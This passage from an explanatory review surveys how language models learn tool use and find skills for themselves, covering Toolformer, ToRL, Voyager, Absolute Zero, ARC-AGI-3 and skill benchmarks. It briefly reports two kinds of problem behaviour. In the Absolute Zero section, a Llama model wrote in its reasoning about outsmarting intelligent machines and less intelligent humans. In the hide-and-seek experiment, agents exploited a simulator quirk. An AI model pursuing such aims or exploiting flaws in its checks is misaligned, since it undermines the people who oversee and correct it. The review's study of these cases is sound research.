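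| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 39.8 | 14.0 | 0.8 | 65.9 |

Most of the gain disappears when calculator calls are disabled. GPT-J had mainly learned where to call the calculator and what expression to give it, while the calculator did the arithmetic. The 14.8% score without calls suggests that GPT-J also learned a little arithmetic from the results in its training text.

When Toolformer called a tool depended heavily on a decoding rule, although Schick and colleagues describe the model as deciding this for itself. The rule started a call whenever the call marker was among the ten most likely next tokens. With ordinary greedy decoding, the model called a tool on only 8.5% of the questions in WebQuestions, another general-knowledge test, and scored 19.3%, compared with 18.9% without tools. With the rule, it called a tool on every question and scored 26.3%.

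People also supplied the example calls, the tools, the margins and the rules for picking promising text, such as requiring at least three numbers for the calculator. The web text served as the check, much as in Quiet-STaR. GPT-J generated the calls and their positions, and its own predictions determined which calls were kept. This is bootstrapping in the sense of training on filtered outputs, but it began with demonstrations. It was also limited because the model generated each call separately, so the training data contained no examples of one tool's result being used in another call.

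### Code that pays off

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use tools without example calls. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) connected Qwen2.5-Math base models to a Python interpreter and trained them on 28,740 competition problems. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, with no bonus for using code. Over the first 100 training steps, the share of answers that contained code rose from 40% to 80%, and more of the programs ran without errors.

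Li and colleagues write that such abilities emerged "without explicit instruction". But their prompt included the request "Please integrate natural language reasoning with programs to solve the problem", so the tool use was not unprompted. The starting figure of 40% also shows that the base model already wrote programs when solving mathematics, so reinforcement learning did not have to teach it Python. Random rewards had strengthened the same habit in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

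*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) describes a similar experiment with the general Qwen2.5 base models, which have had less mathematics-specific training. The reward again depended on the outcome, and the training included no examples of tool use. The harness ran any Python block the model wrote and inserted a notice beginning "Tool call count has been exhausted" once the model had used up its calls. Code use dipped and then rose, reaching 89% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

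These models also had a head start. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) recounts Shao and colleagues' finding that the general Qwen2.5 base model also reasoned in code, and that rewarding correct answers without an interpreter made code less common. Its accuracy rose mainly because it switched to reasoning in words. With an interpreter, code eventually became more common. The experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests the models learned that writing code was worthwhile when something ran it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost never used code on two kinds of logic puzzle, before or after reinforcement learning. A reward for correct answers cannot reinforce the use of a tool that the model never tries.

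The 7-billion-parameter models scored as follows:

| Model | Interpreter | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | Yes | 26.7 | 16.7 | 78.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | No | 33.3 | 6.7 | 77.2 |
| ToRL | Yes | 43.3 | 30.0 | 82.2 |
| Model from *Agent RL Scaling Law* | Yes | 50.0 | 26.7 | 80.2 |

ToRL's advantage is real but smaller than reported. Li and colleagues give it an average of 62.1% over five tests, but the five scores they list average 56.1%, which reduces its lead over Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct from 14.7 points to 8.7. The MATH-500 scores are also somewhat suspect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. AIME 2025 is a fairer test because it is newer than the Qwen2.5 models, but ToRL's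 lead there is four problems out of 30.

*Agent RL Scaling Law* also compares models with different limits on calls to the code interpreter. Over seven tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 10.6% with no calls, 10.3% with up to two and 17.2% with up to 20. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 31.0% when trained with up to 20 calls and 22.7% when trained with none. At 32 billion parameters, the tool-using models averaged between 34.2% and 39.3%, while an earlier model that reasoned only in text averaged 35.9%. The larger model may have needed the interpreter less. More than 90% of the correct answers that used code involved only one call.

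### Agents that had never read anything

All these language models had been trained on text about programs, calculators and search engines before they used one, but Baker and colleagues trained their agents without any text. The agents were small neural networks, with 1.6 million parameters, that learned by playing hide-and-seek against each other in a physics simulator. The hiders earned 1 point at each step when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, but they earned nothing for touching an object.

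Their strategies developed in stages:

| Games played, in total | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers climb in over ramps |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter |

The researchers had expected no new strategies after the ramps were locked. They had not planned for a quirk of the simulator that let an agent ride a box by pushing itself along while holding the box beneath it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

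The hide-and-seek agents are a much clearer case of a bootstrapped capability than ToRL. They had no demonstrations or instructions, and they couldn't use tools this way at the start. The designers still supplied a lot, including movable objects, ready-made "grab" and "lock" actions, and a game in which each side's progress gave the other a new problem. When Baker and colleagues varied the rooms less, fewer stages of strategy appeared. The skills were also narrow. On separate tests of memory, navigation and construction, agents trained on hide-and-seek did better than untrained ones on several tasks, but not drastically.

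Learning from scratch took far more attempts. ToRL's 100 steps, with 128 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, come to about 200,000 attempts, while the first shelters took more than a hundred times as many games. The tasks are hardly comparable, but the difference gives some idea of how much a language model's earlier training helps.

### What a tool adds

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue that tools do more than sharpen a model, because they put new solutions within its reach. Their proof imagines a problem whose solution requires the output of a black box, an unpredictable string of m bits. A model that can call the box gets the string for certain, while the same model without the box has to guess it. For a solution y, the probabilities are related by

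p_text(y) = p_tool(y) · 2⁻ᵐ.

With m = 20, the model without the box is about a million times less likely to write the solution. With m = 256, no realistic number of attempts would be enough.

Few mathematics problems contain a black box, so their second argument matters more in practice. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write. A model that checked each number in words would need many millions of tokens, far more than it can process. A model therefore cannot carry out some methods in text, even if it could describe them perfectly.

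Lin and Xu compared Qwen3-8B without tools to a version they had trained to use Python. Omni-MATH-512 is a set of 512 hard olympiad-level problems.

| Attempts per problem | AIME 2025, text (%) | AIME 2025, tool (%) | Omni-MATH-512, text (%) | Omni-MATH-512, tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 35.9 | 51.3 |
| 16 | 76.1 | 91.2 | 55.7 | 72.3 |
| 256 | 86.7 | 96.7 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

Unlike the base models in the pass@k dispute, the text model never caught up with the tool-using model. Of all the problems in Omni-MATH-512, the tool-using model solved 15.4% that the text model had missed in 256 attempts, and failed on 1.8% that the text model had solved. The tool-using model was still about nine points ahead on the problems least suited to computation.

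The obvious objection is that the added ability belongs to the model and the interpreter together. Lin and Xu define the tool-using model as a "system" of a language model and an external oracle. *Agentic Large Language Models*, the textbook van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) wrote for their course, states the same idea as an equation, "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The proof assumes that the language model is identical with and without the tool, so it cannot show that the model learned anything. The same proof would apply to a telephone directory, which lets any model that can look up a name produce numbers it would never have guessed.

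The model's part is nontrivial despite this objection. In one of Lin and Xu's examples, the task is to count the pairs (m, n), each up to 100, for which a polygon with m sides of one length and n of another fits in a certain circle. The model turned the geometry into a single equation, then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs and printed 940. Python ran the checks but could not have found the equation. It is fair to say that the model can reduce the problem to something a computer can check, and that the model and Python together can solve it.

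The two models in the experiment also differed in both tool access and training, since the tool-using model had gone through reinforcement learning and the text model was the ordinary Qwen3-8B. Some of the gap could come from training, and some would probably appear if the ordinary model were given an interpreter. When Lin and Xu adjusted the training to favour early code, the average number of code rounds rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per problem, with no clear change in accuracy.

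### The same tool before and after training

A better test of learning gives both models the tool. Zhai and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a search tool that returned paragraphs from a small collection. They trained one copy of the model to imitate 200 expert solutions and another by GRPO on the same 200 questions, rewarding only correct answers. They measured PASS@(k,T), which is pass@k with a limit of T rounds of tool use per attempt. The limit matters for questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where extra attempts with one search each do not help because the model has to find the director before it can search for the nationality.

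With 64 attempts and up to five rounds, the models solved this many of 100 questions of each kind:

| Questions | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "genuinely enlarges" what the agent can do on chained searches, but the evidence is thin. The trained model solved five questions that the original model did not, and failed one that the original solved. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. In mathematics, where the model had no tool, it gained three questions and lost three. A question that the original model answers on average once in 100 attempts would go unsolved in 64 attempts about half the time. With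 a single attempt, the trained model was slightly worse than the original on chained searches, at 33.5% compared with 36.3%.

The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine chained questions that the imitation-trained model missed, and missed only one that the imitation-trained model solved. Chance would produce such a split about 2% of the time. The imitation-trained model also varied its searches much less, averaging 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 after reinforcement learning. Zhai and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning shifted the model towards search strategies it already had, which sounds more like sharpening existing skills than discovering new ones.

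Small tests can mislead, so larger ones would help. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) compared training methods on the number puzzle Countdown. On 50 problems, a model trained with GRPO looked worse than an imitation-trained one when both had several attempts, but on 1,024 problems it was consistently better.

### Choosing and making tools

Deciding whether to use a tool is a separate skill from using it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested this on 2,700 tasks, some of which the models could do unaided. Prompts that discouraged unnecessary calls gave only crude control, and on hard tasks accuracy dropped a lot for each call avoided. Yet the models were making poor use of information they already had. A simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity, before the model wrote anything, whether the task needed a tool. Using the classifier's result to write the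 first sentence of the reply gave a better balance between calls and accuracy.

Models can also write their own tools. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model trained to write a Python function for each problem, describe its inputs, and then call it. Other systems surveyed in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) build libraries of stored skills by splitting such functions into reusable parts, merging duplicates and deleting those no longer needed. These new tools still rely on an existing programming language and interpreter, and in systems like LATM the designers have already decided that the model should make a tool.

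*Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) tests whether models build a tool without being told to. In its game, a model has to open about ten locked doors. Examining a door drops a random key and a fragment of one of several types. The model can keep examining doors until it has every key, or it can discover that two particular types of fragment combine into a machine that produces the key to any door. Meaningless letters replace all the names, so the model cannot rely on what it has read about keys and machines. With ten doors, the model can take at most 47 actions, 20% more than collecting keys takes on average.

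They split the chance of success, S, into parts:

S = C · R · E + G.

C is the chance of holding the right fragments, R the chance of building the machine once the model holds them, E the chance of winning once it has built the machine, and G the chance of winning without it. With invented numbers, two models might compare like this:

| | C | R | E | G | Builds the machine | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
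| Smaller model | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 42% | 35% |
| Larger model | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 27% | 64% |

Larger models generally won more often, but Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters built it less often than the 4-billion version. The difference lay in R, which Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues call "recognition". They found the same trend among Qwen models in a second test, where the model could do a long division by hand or try unlabelled tools, one of which gave the answer.

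"Recognition" may be the wrong word for R, because a model that notices the machine but judges it safer to keep collecting keys gets the same low score as one that never notices it. Larger models are presumably also better at long division, so they have less reason to try a tool called "k". The experiment does show that a model's skill with tools doesn't always match its tendency to look for them, and that a test that gives the model a tool or tells it to make one measures only the skill.

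## Finding skills without set tasks or instructions

A model playing *Lomekwi* could choose whether to build a tool, but the game set the goal of opening every door. In skill discovery, a system chooses something to practise, gets it to work and keeps the result for later use. This differs from self-training on problems chosen by people, which the model only has to solve.

A system can choose well what to practice but fail to keep what it learns, like a pianist who picks ideal exercises and forgets them overnight. It can also keep its skills but choose badly, like a pianist who plays the same easy scale every day. Where a system keeps its skills also matters, because if they are in a file of programs, the model's weights haven't changed and deleting the file removes the skills.

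### Voyager

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, connected GPT-4 to Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them without any fixed goal. Their agent runs in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a text description of the agent's belongings, surroundings and past tasks, and proposes the next task. Its prompt gives the overall aim, to "discover as many diverse things as possible", and warns against tasks that are too hard.
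2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task. Its prompt includes the five most relevant programs from a library of earlier successes.
3. The program runs in the game, and GPT-4 uses any error messages to revise it.
4. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to change.
5. A successful program goes into the library, where later programs can build on it. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

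For example, when a program failed to make a stone shovel, the feedback was that the agent needed two more sticks, and GPT-4 added code to make them.

Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. The table gives the number of rounds needed to reach each level of tools, averaged over three runs. AutoGPT is an agent that splits a goal into smaller ones but has no skill library.

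| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run only |

The library made little difference to the early tools. Without it, though, the agent tended to stop finding new items in the later stages.

Wang and colleagues also moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and set it four unfamiliar goals, such as making a compass. With its library, Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking about 20 rounds each. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 but usually took 26 rounds or more. AutoGPT failed every time on its own and succeeded four times with Voyager's library. The stored programs helped both agents, but for GPT-4 in Voyager's loop they mostly saved time.

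GPT-4's choice of tasks mattered more. When the researchers replaced it with a random order, the number of items fell by 93%, because many tasks came up before the agent could do them. Removing the second copy of GPT-4, which checked for success, cut the number by 73%.

### How much GPT-4 knew about Minecraft

Minecraft is one of the most written-about games, so GPT-4's training data very probably included guides to it. Wang and colleagues say that their method of choosing tasks draws on the knowledge GPT-4 gained from the internet. Such guides contain a sensible order of tasks (wood before stone, stone before iron), and Voyager depended heavily on that order, since its performance collapsed when the order was random.

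GPT-4's mistakes also suggest that it was working from memory. It already had a good idea of how Minecraft works, and feedback from the game corrected it. It sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game at the time. It also wrote a program for an "acacia axe", because the game has acacia wood and wooden axes, and an error message then led it to make an ordinary wooden axe instead.

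Memory can't explain everything. A hand-designed task list did worse than GPT-4's own choices, partly because the list didn't reflect what the agent had or where it was. GPT-4 also had to write programs that ran, and many did not at first. But people had supplied functions for actions such as mining a block or crafting an item, so GPT-4 didn't have to learn to control the agent's movements or hands.

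Voyager therefore discovered working programs, but GPT-4 already knew most of what was possible in the game. A version of Minecraft with invented names and altered recipes would test discovery better. *Lomekwi* replaced names with meaningless letters for the same reason. GPT-4 also learned nothing permanent, since its weights never changed.

### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains the skills into the weights instead. One model writes coding problems, solves them, and learns from both, without any problems or answers written by people. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the program's output for that input, with one part missing for the model to work out.

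Take a program that squares a number and adds 1. With the input 3, it gives 10.

| Type | What the solver sees | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 3 | The output, 10 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 10 | An input that gives 10 |
| Induction | A description and some pairs, such as 1 → 2 and 2 → 5 | A program that also fits hidden pairs, such as 4 → 17 |

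In the abduction problem, −3 and 3 are both correct answers, so the check runs the program on the solver's input and compares the outputs. In induction, the hidden pairs make it harder for the solver to pass by listing the visible answers.

Training repeats these steps:

1. The model sees a few earlier problems of one type and writes a different one. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
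2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the output becomes the answer key.
3. The model tries to solve the valid problems, and Python checks its answers.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model for both roles.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they write that the model could have started without it.

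A proposer that earned rewards for any valid problem could keep writing trivial ones. The proposer's reward therefore depends on how often the same model, acting as solver, succeeds:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise,

where s is the share of the solver's attempts that are correct. With eight attempts, this gives:

| Correct attempts | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 |
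| 4 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring problems of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to problems the solver gets right only once. It also measures difficulty rather than learning, so a long, tedious multiplication could earn as much as a problem that requires a new idea.

In one problem from the experiments, the model had written a program that keeps running totals of a list and looks for two totals that differ by a target number. The solver had to find an input for which the program returns 1. It tried the list 1, 2 with a target of 1, worked out the totals 1 and 3, and saw that they differ by 2. After three more failures it tried 2, −1, 1. The totals are 2, 1 and 2. The last two differ by 1, so the program returns the earlier one, 1. The proposer had used a different input, but the answer counted as correct.

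### Self-made problems against human ones

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of programming problems and six of mathematics, and compared them with models trained on problems that people had collected. Their headline is that Absolute Zero beat the best earlier model of its size by 1.8 points. That comparison mixes different starting models, so it is more informative to group the results by starting model:

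| Starting model | Training problems | Coding (%) | Mathematics (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No further training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 collected (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 collected (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-made | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | No further training | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
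| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 collected (AceCoder) | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Self-made | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

When training started from the general model, self-made problems worked about as well as the smaller human collection and slightly worse than the larger one. They worked clearly better than AceCoder's problems when training started from the coding model. Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 16.0% to 19.2% with self-made problems and to 20.5% with SimpleRL-Zoo's. Self-made problems therefore did not beat human data in every comparison, but it is remarkable that a model can do roughly as well without anyone writing a problem for it.

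The gain in mathematics is the most surprising result, since the model practised only on code. Some of the gain probably came from eliciting ability the model already had. The 14-billion-parameter coding model started at 20.2% in mathematics, below the 23.9% of the 7-billion-parameter version, though the larger model presumably knew at least as much. Training then raised its score to 43.0%. All the scores come from one greedy answer per problem, so they can't show whether the trained models solve any problems that their starting models would miss in hundreds of attempts.

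To test whether learning to choose problems helped, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer untrained. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 45.4%, compared with 46.8% for the full method and 39.8% before training. So about four-fifths of the gain came from practising on problems that the model could write without learning how to choose them. Reducing the variety of problems lowered the average more, to 43.8% when the proposer no longer saw earlier problems and to 43.3% when the model trained only on deduction problems.

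Absolute Zero meets the requirement that a model make its own examples better than most methods in this field. Its designers still chose Python, the three types of problem and the rule for rewarding difficulty, and the Qwen models had already learned to write programs in pretraining. Python also supplied the answer to every problem, an outside check that a vote among the model's own answers cannot provide.

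However, the check covers only the answers. The Llama version once wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such training still needs oversight.

### Whether the gains continue

A system that sets its own problems could in theory keep improving for as long as it runs. In Absolute Zero, the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter coding models were still improving on tests similar to their practice problems after 200 training steps, while the 3-billion-parameter model had levelled off. Training for a few hundred steps gives little evidence of what would happen after many thousands.

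R-Zero, another system from 2025, works without a program to check the answers. It trains a "Challenger" to write questions at the edge of a "Solver's" ability, and treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. This makes the method usable on questions whose answers Python can't check. But majority votes are less reliable on harder questions, so as the Challenger improves, the Solver trains on a larger share of wrong answers. In R-Zero's experiments, the accuracy of the majority answers fell from round to round.

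One option is to reconnect the system to an outside source. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and a solver that can both use a search engine. The proposer writes questions that take different numbers of searches to answer, and it gets less reward for simple questions as the solver improves, which pushes it to write harder ones. Nobody writes questions or answers for the training, but people wrote the documents that the search engine finds. *J-Zero* (2026) instead trains a judge alongside the challenger and solver. A judge could grade answers that no program can check, but if it shares the solver's mistakes, training could reinforce them, as voting does.

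The source of the corrections probably matters more than the number of rounds. Models that trained on their own approved answers to school mathematics stopped improving after two or three rounds, while a model that checked its own sums on a number puzzle kept improving for much longer.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Coding and mathematics tests measure how skilled a system is after training, not how well it learns. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns experience into skill at new tasks, given what it knew beforehand. If two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 50 moves and the other after 50,000, they are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. The comparison would be unfair if only the first player had read the rules in advance.

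Chollet also devised the ARC-AGI tests. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 turn-based puzzle games. The player is told which actions are available but not what they do, what the rules are or how to win. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes how 458 members of the public tried the games under the same conditions, with one attempt at each.

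The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means at least two people beat each one. But in the 25 games with public results, only 145 of 342 individual attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten players beat one game, while only two of 14 beat another.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes on each level relative to the median for people who completed it. If five people finish a level in 12, 20, 30, 34 and 50 actions, the standard is 30. The foundation originally used the second-best player's count, which would be 20 here, but found that this gave luck too much influence. A score of 100% means matching or beating the median on every level, which most of the human testers did not do.

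### From under 1% to 100%

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3 in May 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Scores depend heavily on the harness. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

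| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest with the standard harness, at 81.2%. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for the other two come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The adapter lets the model remember what it has worked out but does not tell it any rules, so it is hard to call the higher scores cheating. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that with similar changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none",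 compared with 35.2% in the standard harness.

With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they won, but says this was wrong for the leading models.

The model recorded what it learned in its own shorthand. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" was a plan for moving coloured parts of a puzzle. In a separate test, it could also write and run code, and without being asked it built up a small set of programs for a maze game: one to find a route, one for combat when guards appeared, one for moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what had happened. People had no code interpreter in their sessions, so this test measures the model and its tools together.

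Smaller models can use the same approach. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests guesses about a game in short bursts of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. The agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using one graphics card and an open model, with no training on the test games.

These results are strong evidence that current models can work out unfamiliar rules and goals for themselves. They are weaker evidence about efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because counting actions leaves out what a player already knew, and a leading model has trained on far more text and code than any person could read. The player also has to find a goal that the game has already fixed, whereas Voyager chose its own goals. The model keeps what it learns about a game only in its notes and context,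 so a new session without them would start from the beginning.

### Skills written down for later

Many companies now give their agents "skills", which are written instructions for a kind of task, often with scripts attached. An agent that could write its own good skills would have a simple way to keep what it learned. *SkillsBench* (2026) tests how much skills help on tasks whose results a program can check. In its latest version, with 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills written by people raised the success rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points.

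Skills that models wrote for themselves did not help. *SoK* (2026) reports from an earlier version, with 86 tasks and seven combinations, that they lowered the success rate by 1.3 points on average. *Skill∞* (2026) found much the same in its own runs:

| Skills available to the agent | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Self-written | 42.9 |
| Written by people | 56.4 |
| Automatically optimised, *SkillEvolver* | 54.5 |
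| Automatically optimised, *Skill∞* | 60.7 |

Models can write useful instructions, despite the weak result in the second row. In the last row, *Skill∞* starts from a generic file and improves it automatically, and the result beat the human-written skills by 4.3 points. The second row's result is probably weak because a model asked to write a skill straight away can put down only what it already knows, which it could have used anyway. Voyager, likewise, stored a program only after it had worked in the game.

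The human-written skills also have the advantage that someone has already picked the right ones for the task, which rarely happens in practice. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) first told agents to load the right skills, then let them decide whether to, and then mixed in irrelevant ones from a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially over these steps, even though the useful skills were always available. Even good skills made results worse on 16 of 84 tasks in the earlier version of SkillsBench, one by 39.3 points, mostly where the model already did well and the instructions interfered.

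### Inventing a better way to train models

The most demanding skill a model could find for itself is a better method of training models, which it could then apply to its successors. It would have to choose which ideas to try, run the experiments and recognise which results were real. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI research avoid the hard part by using narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. In its two case studies, agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

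A more measurable test would have a model try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one it has not seen, and then compare the gains from the two methods. If the human method raises a score from 50 to 60 and the model's method raises it to 52, the model's method achieves 20% of the human gain. The test should include the model's own account of its results, because a system that improves itself has to identify which of its changes worked.

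Such a test would be hard to repeat. Once the human method is public, training data for later models will probably include it, and nobody could tell from the models' scores alone how much came from memory rather than invention. A fair test requires a discovery that people have made but not yet published, as in the two case studies, or one that nobody has made.
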